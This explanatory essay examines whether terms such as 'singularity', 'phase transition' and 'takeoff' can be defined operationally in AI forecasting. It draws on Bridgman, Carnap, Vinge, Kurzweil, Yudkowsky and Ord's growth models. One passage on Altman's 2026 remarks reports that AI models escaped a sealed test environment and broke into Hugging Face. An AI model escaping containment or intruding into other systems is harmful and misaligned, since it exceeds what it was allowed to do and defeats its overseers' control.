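# Loaded words or measurable terms: how to describe AI-driven change in forecasts and science writing

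## What is the disagreement about?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its effects with a few dramatic words, such as "singularity", "phase transition", "takeoff" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Some of these come from the exact sciences. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or undefined, and in physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale state of a system, such as the freezing of water. Forecasters, researchers and journalists disagree about whether such words belong in careful writing about AI. Some would keep only words with definitions that observations could test. Others think measurable substitutes leave out part of what the words mean. Physicists and philosophers had much the same argument from the 1920s to the 1960s about the words "length", "time" and "temperature".

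Words of this kind are loaded terms: they bring associations, or an implied theory, beyond what the writer has stated. Take the sentence "AI will cause a phase transition in the economy." Its author could mean any of the following:

- Output will grow much faster, say by 20% a year instead of 3%.
- The change will be quick. Most of it will happen within two or three years, whatever its size.
- There is a threshold. Up to some level of AI capability little happens, and then a small further step changes a great deal.
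- The economy will follow different rules afterwards. Wages might stop rising when output rises, for instance.
- The change will be hard to undo, so that switching the AI off would not bring the old economy back.
- In some mathematical model of the economy, a quantity jumps when a parameter passes a critical value.

Most of these can be true without the others. Growth could climb smoothly from 3% to 20% over forty years, with no threshold. A change can also be very quick and still reverse itself, as in the spring of 2020, when output in many countries collapsed within weeks and then largely recovered. Two forecasters who put the chance of "a phase transition" at 70% and at 5% may therefore expect the same future. The 2026 announcements that the singularity had arrived are hard to check for the same reason.

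A writer who notices the problem can define the term operationally, by stating what observation or measurement would decide whether it applies: "By a phase transition I mean that world output grows by more than 15% in each of three consecutive years before 2040." The writer can also replace the term with a plain description, such as "AI could make the economy grow several times faster within a few years." This is clearer than the original term, but people could still disagree about whether it came true, because "several times" and "a few years" are imprecise. A third option is to keep the term as shorthand for a longer claim and trust readers to fill in the rest.

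### Bridgman's measuring rod

The classic case for operational definitions comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on high pressures. He had a practical reason to care about definitions, because every known gauge broke down as he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). He had to devise new measures before he could say what pressure he had reached. He had also seen Einstein overturn the assumption that two distant events simply do or do not happen at the same time. Einstein asked how an observer would find out, and the answer turned out to depend on how the observer was moving.

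Bridgman, in *The logic of modern physics* (1927), wanted to keep physicists from being caught off guard like that again, so he treated a concept as "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". His main example is length. To find the length of a house lot, a person lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts how many times the rod fits. For Bridgman, "length" means only this procedure, including precautions about things like temperature.

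Then he applied the concept beyond its ordinary use. The obvious way to measure a moving street car is to climb aboard with the rod. Nobody can climb aboard a star or a cathode particle, so Einstein used another procedure, in which two observers with synchronised clocks note where the two ends of the object are at the same instant and then measure the distance between those places. The two procedures give different numbers for the same fast-moving object. Surveyors measure one base line with a tape and calculate other distances from the angles between beams of light, which assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds. Physicists use no rod at all to find that the planes of atoms in a crystal lie 3 × 10⁻⁸ cm apart. They put X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light.

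Bridgman concluded that each procedure defines a separate concept, which strictly should have its own name. He accepted that physicists could use "length" for all of them if the procedures agree where their ranges overlap, but he thought this convenience made the word ambiguous. He also held that a concept has no meaning in regions where nobody can carry out the procedure that defines it. He wrote that people will talk about such regions anyway, and that they should remember how loosely they are extrapolating.

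Forecasts about AI are mostly statements about such regions. Even "output grows by 20% a year" is less well defined than it looks. Statisticians measure real growth by comparing the prices of similar goods in successive years. They would have to change this procedure in an economy full of goods that nobody could buy the year before, and on Bridgman's view the 20% would then not be quite the same kind of quantity as today's 3%.

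### The objections

Few philosophers now accept Bridgman's rule as he first stated it. One problem is that if a concept is just the procedure for measuring it, every procedure is valid by definition, and no measurement can be criticised. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) describes how psychology students who cannot measure anger directly learn to measure loudness of voice or blood pressure instead, and to call that the operational definition of anger. But people can be loud without being angry. Anyone who understands this already means more by "anger" than loudness, and needs that extra meaning to say that loudness is a poor measure.

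In 1966, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that if each measurement procedure defines its own concept, science faces a "proliferation of concepts" of length and temperature that would be "theoretically endless", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Science would then lose the simple, unified account it was after. Bridgman's answer was that scientists should demonstrate unity rather than assume it at the outset. That is fair, but agreement between instruments cannot demonstrate unity alone. *Operationism again*, a later contribution to the dispute, gives the example of a thermometer and a tape measure round the waist that both read 37. We have reason to think that two procedures measure the same thing only if a theory relates them.

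Hempel also argued that some of the most useful terms in science are only partly connected to measurement. *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (Hempel, 1958) starts from the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. The rule mentions only things that anyone can see, but it is false, because some woods sink and a hollow iron ball floats. Hempel replaces it with a rule about specific gravity, the ratio of an object's weight to its volume. A solid floats when its specific gravity is lower than that of the liquid. This rule has no such exceptions and covers every solid and every liquid. The example is weak evidence against Bridgman, because anyone can measure weight and volume and divide, and Hempel says that he chose it for simplicity. Electric fields and atoms are stronger evidence, and scientists got further with laws about such things than with laws about visible ones.

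Bridgman considerably softened his position. He granted that the stress inside a solid body, which no instrument can measure directly, is a good concept, and he came to ask only that a theory connect to measurement somewhere. In 1938 he admitted that his line about synonymy was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he said that he had created a Frankenstein. Working scientists now use operational definitions more modestly, as provisional statements of which signs they will count as evidence of the thing they are studying. A forecaster's "more than 15% in three consecutive years" is best read in the same way.

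### Carnap's four tests

If a definition is a tool, some definitions will be better than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to say what makes them better. He used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept (the explicandum) with an exact one (the explicatum). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists the four requirements he set in 1950. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating laws or theorems) and as simple as the other three requirements allow.

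The standard small example is "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine accepted planets, only Pluto did not meet this definition. Carnap would have accepted Pluto's exclusion, since he allowed large departures from ordinary usage when they were useful. His own example was the whale, which people commonly called a fish until biologists found it more useful to classify it differently.

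The definition of an economic phase transition as three years of growth above 15% meets the requirements of exactness and simplicity well. It does poorly on similarity because it ignores thresholds, irreversibility and changed rules, which are most of the reasons someone would say "phase transition" rather than "boom". Its fruitfulness is also doubtful, since no economic law includes the 15% figure.

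Carnap did not think that a concept has one correct explication, and his work on the word "confirm" shows why. When scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, they may mean that the hypothesis is now probable, or only that it is more probable than before. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, the two claims are

P(H | E) > t, for some threshold t, and P(H | E) > P(H).

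A medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the disease in the weaker sense, but not in the stronger sense if the threshold t is 50%. Hempel had shown that a few harmless-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap resolved this paradox by showing that some of the assumptions hold for one meaning and some for the other. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, he sometimes confused the two meanings himself in the first edition of his book. Even a careful writer can use one word for two different claims in a long book, and defining the word can expose the confusion.

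Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one does not solve the original problem and serves only "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many such problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so nothing is lost when they disappear. Neither answer fits every case. Someone who asks whether AI will transform working life, and gets a probability for a growth figure, could reasonably side with Strawson. Carnap's method also allows shorthand, because he saw no need to replace a concept that is already clear enough for its purpose.

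### Exact in a model, testable in the world

A term can be exact in Carnap's sense without being testable. A mathematical definition gives a term an exact meaning within a model, but testing a claim that uses the term also requires an operational definition, which ties it to something people can observe. Exponential growth, for example, has a mathematical definition: a quantity y grows exponentially if dy/dt = ky, with k constant. To apply this to a table of annual figures, an economist has to choose which figures stand for y, how many years to cover, and how much the growth rate can vary and still count as constant. Two researchers who accept the same equation can make these choices differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same economy.

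The gap is wider for some terms, whose definitions are precise but give an observer nothing to look for. A singularity in a growth model is a date at which output becomes infinite, and no statistical office will ever record infinite output. The exact definition of a phase transition in physics applies only in the limit of an infinitely large system, but an economy has a finite number of firms.

Bridgman criticized Newton for defining absolute time by a property (it "flows equably") without giving a way to measure it. He wrote that physics built from such concepts is like abstract geometry, and that experiments have to determine whether anything in nature corresponds to them. He added that equations still give results outside the range where their terms have meaning. For example, a formula fitted to the last century's output will produce a number for 2060 even if "output" no longer has a clear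 meaning by then.

### McDermott's renaming test

AI researchers had their own version of this argument early on. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, attacked a habit he called the wishful mnemonic. As Ireson-Paine explains in a summary of the paper, a programmer names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" after what it should one day do. People then take the name as evidence that the code already does it. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's remedy, which is to call the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone can still be convinced that G0034 "implements some part of understanding". McDermott admitted to the habit himself and thought the programmer was the person most likely to be misled.

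Mitchell extends the criticism to the names of tests. Researchers called one set of language tasks the General Language Understanding Evaluation. After programs outscored people on such benchmarks, a headline said that Microsoft's model had beaten humans at "natural-language understanding". Had the test been called G0034, readers would have had to ask what was in it. Mitchell answers the defence that such words are "simply shorthand" and that scientists know better by arguing that the public and the press do not, and that the words can unconsciously shape experts' thinking too. Her evidence for these effects on people's thinking consists of quotations and headlines, which fit the claim but cannot show that plainer names would have led to soberer headlines.

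The test turns the opening example into "AI will cause a G0034 in the economy", from which a reader learns almost nothing. A physicist loses very little when "electron" is replaced with a meaningless label, because the laws about electrons hold just as well under the new name. So even a theoretical term passes the test if its author has stated enough laws, models or measurements to convey its meaning without the word.

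### The case for each side

Those who would define or drop loaded terms can argue that writers lose nothing by stating a definite claim, and should not sound as if they have one when they don't. A forecast with undefined terms cannot fail, because the forecaster can choose their meaning afterwards. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to the name of the field. She writes that people apply "artificial intelligence" to protein-structure prediction, chess programs, machine translation and chatbots, and that discussions without a working definition "risk incoherence". She declines to define the term in her own article and examines what people have used it to do.

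Those who want to keep the loaded terms can use an argument from Hempel. Scientists often improve the measure of a concept as they learn more, which they can do only if the concept is more than its current measure. A forecaster who in 2020 had equated AGI with a score on one test could not have said, once a program reached that score, that the test was a bad one. A loaded term may also describe an expected pattern (speed, threshold and irreversibility together) that no single statistic captures, under conditions where nobody yet knows which statistic will matter. On this view, an early definition is a guess about which part of the pattern is important, and readers may mistake its precision for knowledge. Defenders of "phase transition" in economics still have to show either that they have laws that make the term worth having, as defenders of "electron" did, or that using the term helps them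 look for such laws.

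## What has "singularity" meant, and who wants to drop it?

People have written about a coming "singularity" in human history since 1958. The word has meant faster technological change, a limit on what anyone can predict, the arrival of minds cleverer than ours, and the moment when progress starts to slow down. Partly because of this confusion, some of the people most interested in the idea had given up the word by the mid-2010s. In 2025 and 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced that the singularity was arriving, and the argument over its meaning started again.

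### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought up the word in an obituary of his friend John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and modern computing. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of life kept changing faster, as if humanity were "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on. He gave no date or cause, did not mention intelligent machines, and did not make clear which of the two men had used the word. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, wrote that von Neumann had "forecasted" the singularity, a much firmer claim than Ulam made.

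Both men knew "essential singularity" as a technical term. At an ordinary singularity, a function may simply become infinite, as 1/z does at zero. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero. It grows without limit as z approaches zero through the positive numbers, shrinks towards zero through the negative numbers, and circles without settling through the imaginary numbers. If Ulam had this meaning in mind, he was comparing the future to a point where behaviour becomes wild, rather than to infinite progress. He may also just have meant "fundamental".

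The idea of an intelligence explosion arose separately, in 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would need to invent nothing else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought that someone would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was specific enough to test, and it was wrong. The missed date does not refute his argument, which depends on further improvements staying within reach. If the easy improvements come first, each machine could be more intelligent than the last and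 still take longer to design a better one.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, brought the word and the idea together. By his own account, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces a passage he published in *Omni* magazine the next year. In it, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared what would follow to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was concerned partly as a writer, because he thought nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to slow things down.

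A decade later, Vinge set out the argument in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Quoting Good at length, he argued that progress would then go much faster because the new minds would create still more intelligent ones. He called the event a singularity because it would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

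Vinge considered other routes to superhuman intelligence besides AI. Computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building AI. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, whereas he thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technological progress.

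The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes him defining it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil's definition describes a period rather than a point, as Vinge's did, and does not mention superhuman minds.

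Kurzweil reached his conclusion by extending trends. He argues that technology grows exponentially, at a rate that itself rises, because people use each generation of technology to make the next and put more resources into a technology as it becomes more effective. The LessWrong wiki gives his date for the singularity as 2045. Nothing in his forecast becomes infinite. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports that Kurzweil tentatively ruled out faster kinds of growth because he found infinite information so unlikely.

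### Three schools and nine senses

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to sort out these uses. Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the past is a poor guide to how much will change. | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
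| Event horizon | Minds cleverer than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody can predict anything about the future after that point. |
| Intelligence explosion | Cleverer minds can use their intelligence to become cleverer still. | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits. |

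The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, to forecast what computers will do in 2099. If AI passes human intelligence before then, the event-horizon school holds that such a forecast is impossible, while the intelligence-explosion school holds that the progress it predicts is far too slow.

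The disagreement is about what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives. Vinge also gave dates, but someone can predict when it will arrive without predicting what will follow. A reader who sees "singularity by 2045" cannot tell whether the author expects to know what 2046 will be like. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the three schools into "Singularity paste".

Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, found nine senses in the literature:

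- accelerating change
- technology that helps people to develop better technology
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence, by whatever route
- a prediction horizon
- a phase transition, by which he means a shift to new forms of organisation
- a complexity disaster, in which a more connected society becomes richer and less stable until it reaches a crisis
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
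- infinite progress within a finite time

Sandberg notes that few people, if any, believe in the last of these. The word still suggests it, though, and some critics have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because they assume it must involve a mathematical infinity. The list also includes "phase transition" as a meaning of "singularity", so defining one term by the other doesn't clarify either.

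In some of these senses the singularity has already happened. The economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into hunting, farming and industrial eras, in which output doubled about every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. Sandberg counts the shifts between these eras as past singularities of the phase-transition kind. If a singularity is an inflexion point, D. J. LePoire's estimate puts the one for physics at about 1925. Two people could therefore agree that a singularity is behind us when one means the industrial revolution and the other means the point a century ago when physics began to slow down. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference who thought that a gentle version, with people and machines growing together into one large organism, had happened centuries ago.

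Eden, writing for a think tank called the Sapience Project, proposed a formula to cover every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The formula is useful because it excludes some forecasts, such as one in which AI doubles economic growth without ever surpassing human intelligence.

It does less well on Carnap's requirement of exactness. Eden does not say how much acceleration is enough, and allows the discontinuity to last anything from a few hours to several decades, which is a long time for a discontinuity. Eden also concludes that the word still covers two very different scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence, and one in which people become superintelligent by merging with technology, and overcome disease and ageing. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of "a singularity"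 under this definition has not said how likely each scenario is.

### The retreat from the word

Complaints about the name were already common in 1998. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea that year. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Peter McCluskey wanted to rename it "the transcendence" or something similar, because he thought the mathematical associations of "singularity" encouraged apocalyptic thinking. Vinge agreed that the word's greatest weakness was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite, which he had not meant. He liked "transcendence" but noted that it had religious associations.

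The philosopher Nick Bostrom split Vinge's idea into very fast technological progress, superintelligence and unpredictability. If the first two came about but people could still predict a good deal, he asked, would that mean there had been no singularity, or that Vinge had described it wrongly? Bostrom regarded this as a purely verbal question, but he thought people would misunderstand each other until they settled it.

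Yudkowsky took the second view in the open discussion that followed. Hanson explained that he had asked specifically about Vinge's concept to avoid "this elephant that becomes all things to all people". In a message headed *Singularity*, Yudkowsky answered that Vinge had noticed the singularity, not invented it. This resembles Hempel's defence of theoretical terms, but scientists who use such a term normally have some way to identify the thing it names, such as an effect they want to explain. In 1998 people could identify the singularity only by descriptions of it, and those descriptions differed.

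Bostrom later dropped the word in favor of more precise terms in *Superintelligence* (2014), because people had used "singularity" in so many senses and had come to associate it with utopian ideas. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.

Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, later asked on Twitter why people who discuss the future of humanity were using "singularity" less, given that many of them still expected an intelligence explosion. Rob Bensinger, then at the renamed institute, offered three narrower terms. "Rapid capability gain" means AI quickly goes from having little impact on the world to having an enormous one. A "hard takeoff" is a rapid capability gain that is also discontinuous, and an "intelligence explosion" is a hard takeoff caused by AI improving itself.

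Ladish found these distinctions useful but insufficient. "Intelligence explosion" sounded to him like a process, and he wanted a word for the outcome. Nate Soares, a colleague of Bensinger's, replied that he still used "singularity" for the event and "post-singularity" for the time after it. He traced this usage to Vinge's point that the arrival of superintelligence makes it hard for people to see what comes next.

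Ladish noticed a real gap, since someone can believe in the event and reject the process. For example, Vinge's biologists might produce superhuman people over generations, without an explosion. A plain phrase such as "the arrival of superhuman intelligence" would fill most of this gap. It leaves out the idea that prediction becomes harder afterwards, but a writer who believes that can say so in another sentence.

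The narrower terms have not kept fixed meanings either. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has expected both a slow takeoff and an intelligence explosion, which would be contradictory under Bensinger's definitions. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the term further, by how much of the work AI has to take over. In the first type, AI speeds up progress by improving software alone. The second also requires AI to improve chip technology, and the third requires it to improve chip production as well. Readers can at least check these types against what AI systems are doing in laboratories and chip factories.

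### Musk, Altman and their critics

While specialists were dividing "singularity" into narrower concepts, business leaders went back to using it as a single term. On 23 February 2025 Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." In June Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman (2026) quotes both in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and takes the event horizon to mean a point of no return, where AI becomes able to improve itself without human help.

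Yudkowsky had used "event horizon" for the limit on prediction, but the term also suggests a point of no return. A black hole's horizon is both, since nothing that crosses it can come back, including the light that would show an outsider what is happening inside. In a forecast, one can occur without the other. People could foresee a development and be unable to stop it, or miss one that they still had time to stop. The metaphor is also convenient for anyone who wants to announce a crossing, because an astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon. By that analogy, a reader who sees nothing unusual has no reason to think Altman wrong.

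Musk made the claim again in January 2026. On 25 July Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied that nobody knows what the word means, and that as far as he knew none of the executives had defined it. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, did not choose a definition himself. He went through several and argued that none of them applied:

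- Technology has not grown beyond human control, because people could still shut AI systems off. A person at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
- Humans have not merged with AI through brain implants, which is a definition he takes from an interview with Kurzweil.
- People can still look into the future.
- AI is not far beyond every human at everything, as Good's argument requires. Marcus had once listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, and by his count current systems could do no more than two.

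This is a sensible way to answer a claim whose author has not defined it, because if every reasonable reading is false, nobody needs to know which one Altman meant. But it only works if the list of readings is complete, and Marcus left out accelerating change, the reading that suits Altman best. He also said little about prediction beyond his view that we are not there yet. His evidence on Good's definition has dated the fastest. Within weeks, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. That would not satisfy Good, who asked for superiority in all intellectual activities, but the gap Marcus described is narrowing.

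Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter also rejected Altman's claim, but for almost the opposite reason. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they wrote that the term "has a precise meaning", which they credited to Vinge. On their account, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, and change then becomes too fast for people to predict or control. This is narrower than what Vinge wrote, since some of the routes to the singularity he described involve improving humans.

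They argued that today's AI does not meet either condition. A language model's internal settings do not change while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To improve it, engineers have to train it again. This shows that a model does not rewrite itself as it runs, but Good's argument does not require that, because his machine designs a better machine. Whether his argument applies to today's AI depends on how much of the design work AI does and whether people still have to start and direct it. Riemer and Peter accept that AI already does some of this work but insist that people are still in charge.

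Their other argument undermines their definition. They say that humans and machines are not climbing the same ladder, so it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. If so, nobody could establish that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a definition that includes this condition is not usefully precise. Good's wording avoids the problem because a machine can surpass people at each intellectual activity even if there is no single scale of intelligence.

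### Is it a claim about prediction?

Vinge's defenders reply that he had one definite claim in mind and that the metaphor expresses it well. *What the Singularity Actually Means* (Magnus, 2026), an essay that Daniel Miessler planned and his AI assistant wrote, defines the singularity as the point at which human forecasting stops working, and distinguishes it from AGI, which is a measurable property of a machine. On this view, a high score on an AI benchmark is almost no evidence that the singularity is near.

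Writers disagree about how much forecasting would stop working. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Vinge said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Hanson objected in 1998 that this idea had become a "mental block" that kept clever people from thinking further. He argued that a creature that can think in general terms, as humans can and goldfish cannot, can understand something about minds much more capable than its own. Bostrom added that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

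Vinge retreated to the weaker claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", although his intuition still favoured the stronger version. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in the new wording. Vinge explained that he had borrowed the word from general relativity for the idea of a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated one. He also named signs to look for, such as lasting technological unemployment, and thought it quite possible that the singularity would never come because people would fail to manage complex software.

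This is a substantive claim that someone could deny, but it is incomplete until the writer says what people will be unable to predict. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version with the chess computer Deep Blue, arguing that you would have to play as well as it did to know where it would move. But a spectator who could not predict its moves could still have bet sensibly on it to win.

A limit on prediction can even be exact. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set prices step by step, and under some conditions the prices become chaotic. Small errors then grow exponentially. If an error of size d grows to d·e^(λt) after time t, a forecaster who can tolerate an error of size D can see ahead for a time of

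T = ln(D/d) / λ.

With λ equal to 1 per year, data ten times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 2.3 years. Unlike Vinge's horizon, this one stays a fixed distance ahead of the forecaster, as the limit on weather forecasts does, so nobody ever reaches it. Vinge's horizon is tied to an event, and people living through that event would find their forecasts much worse than before.

Altman's remark on the podcast is therefore odd. Right after announcing that we are in the singularity, he said he thought it was going to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". If he meant the word in Vinge's original sense, his announcement left him no grounds for that prediction.

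## Can "singularity" be defined so that it could be tested?

In mathematics, a "singularity" is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. This definition avoids most of the confusion among the word's other senses, but it helps forecasters only if someone could find out whether AI is heading for such a point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines this question for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls growth "singular" if it becomes infinite at a finite time. He concludes that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, and that measurements alone cannot show whether it is under way.

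### Growth that reaches infinity

Recent models of self-improving AI often use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

A is the AI's capability on some scale, k is a constant, and r describes how strongly current capability affects the speed of further improvement. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

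Suppose that A starts at 1 and k = 1. With r = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, and A never becomes infinite. With r = 2, the first doubling takes 1/2 a unit, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. These times add up to 1, so A doubles infinitely often before t = 1, and its graph has a vertical asymptote there. With r = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the previous one. These times have a finite sum too, and the asymptote comes at t = 10. For any r above 1,

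A(t) = [1 − (r − 1)t]^(−1/(r − 1)),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(r − 1).

The curve for r = 1.1 looks almost exponential at first. At t = 1 it is at 2.87, while the exponential is at 2.72. By t = 5 the figures are 1,024 and 148, and by t = 9 they are 10 billion and about 8,100.

Ord then replaces kA^r with any function f(A) that stays positive. Climbing a small distance dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ takes

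∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

A has a singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For f(A) = A log A the integral is infinite, although growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential. Starting from 2, A reaches about 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3, but it is finite at every date. Ord suggests that such growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from one another. With kA^r, all super-exponential growth leads to a singularity, so a modeller who considers only that equation will not notice that super-exponential growth can occur without one.

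### How long each round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in rounds. They train a model, use it to help design the next one, and train that. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time stays fixed, a singularity is impossible no matter how large the gains are, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

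For example, if each round lasts one unit of time and adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and stays finite after every round. The continuous version of this rule is the case r = 2, which reaches infinity at t = 1, when the first round ends. Doubling times, which forecasters often track, cannot be used to distinguish the two versions, because they shrink towards zero in both, even though the rounds never get shorter.

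Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described in 1985 how rounds could get shorter. Suppose that digital researchers take over the work of doubling computer speeds. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so they need half the time for the next one. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years,

with infinitely many doublings inside those four years. Ord generalises this to a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. A has a singularity exactly when T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... has a finite sum and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... grows without limit.

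A process must meet both conditions to have a singularity, and Ord gives two examples where this leads to strange results. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two units of time. But this process never has a singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no finite sum. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. After 90 units of time, A is only about 226, but the lengths of the rounds add up to about 100.6 units, and A becomes infinite at that point. Most people who worry about a singularity would be more worried by the first process.

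Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. Better methods of training a model take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that progress will accelerate while AI takes over the work from people, continue exponentially at a faster rate once generations are as short as they can get, and finally level off.

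### What depends on the scale

There is no agreed scale for the intelligence of AI, and the same growth can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess players' Elo ratings, for instance, are essentially logarithms of a measure of strength based on the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means roughly exponentially on the underlying measure. Ord sees no clear reason to call either description more correct.

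A singularity remains when a measure is replaced by its logarithm, but super-exponential growth may not. If a measure A grows as e^(t²), it is super-exponential, but its logarithm, t², is not. If A = 1/(1 − t), both A and its logarithm become infinite at t = 1. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does. Researchers choosing between similar measures have to settle which scale is the natural one before saying that progress is super-exponential, but not before asking about a singularity.

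Some measures are not similar, and an infinity may then come only from the choice of scale. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. If an AI fails at a fraction p of its tasks, it completes about 1/p tasks per failure. Suppose p falls steadily from 100% at t = 0 to zero at t = 1. The AI then completes 10 tasks per failure at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and infinitely many at t = 1. This matches the curve for r = 2, but the number becomes infinite only because the AI's success rate has reached 100%.

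A measure of AI progress can become infinite because of how it is defined, even if the AI still has limits. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, after a mistake in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The AI evaluator METR publishes a time horizon, which expresses capability as the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It could in principle become infinite if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses, even if that AI still lacked creativity or learned slowly.

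### Exact, but not operational

Ord's definition of a singularity is exact, but forecasters can't use it to tell from finite data whether one is coming unless they assume a particular form for f(A). His integral covers every level of capability up to infinity, while measurements cover only a finite range. That range contributes a finite amount to the integral, and the rest could be finite or infinite whatever the measurements were.

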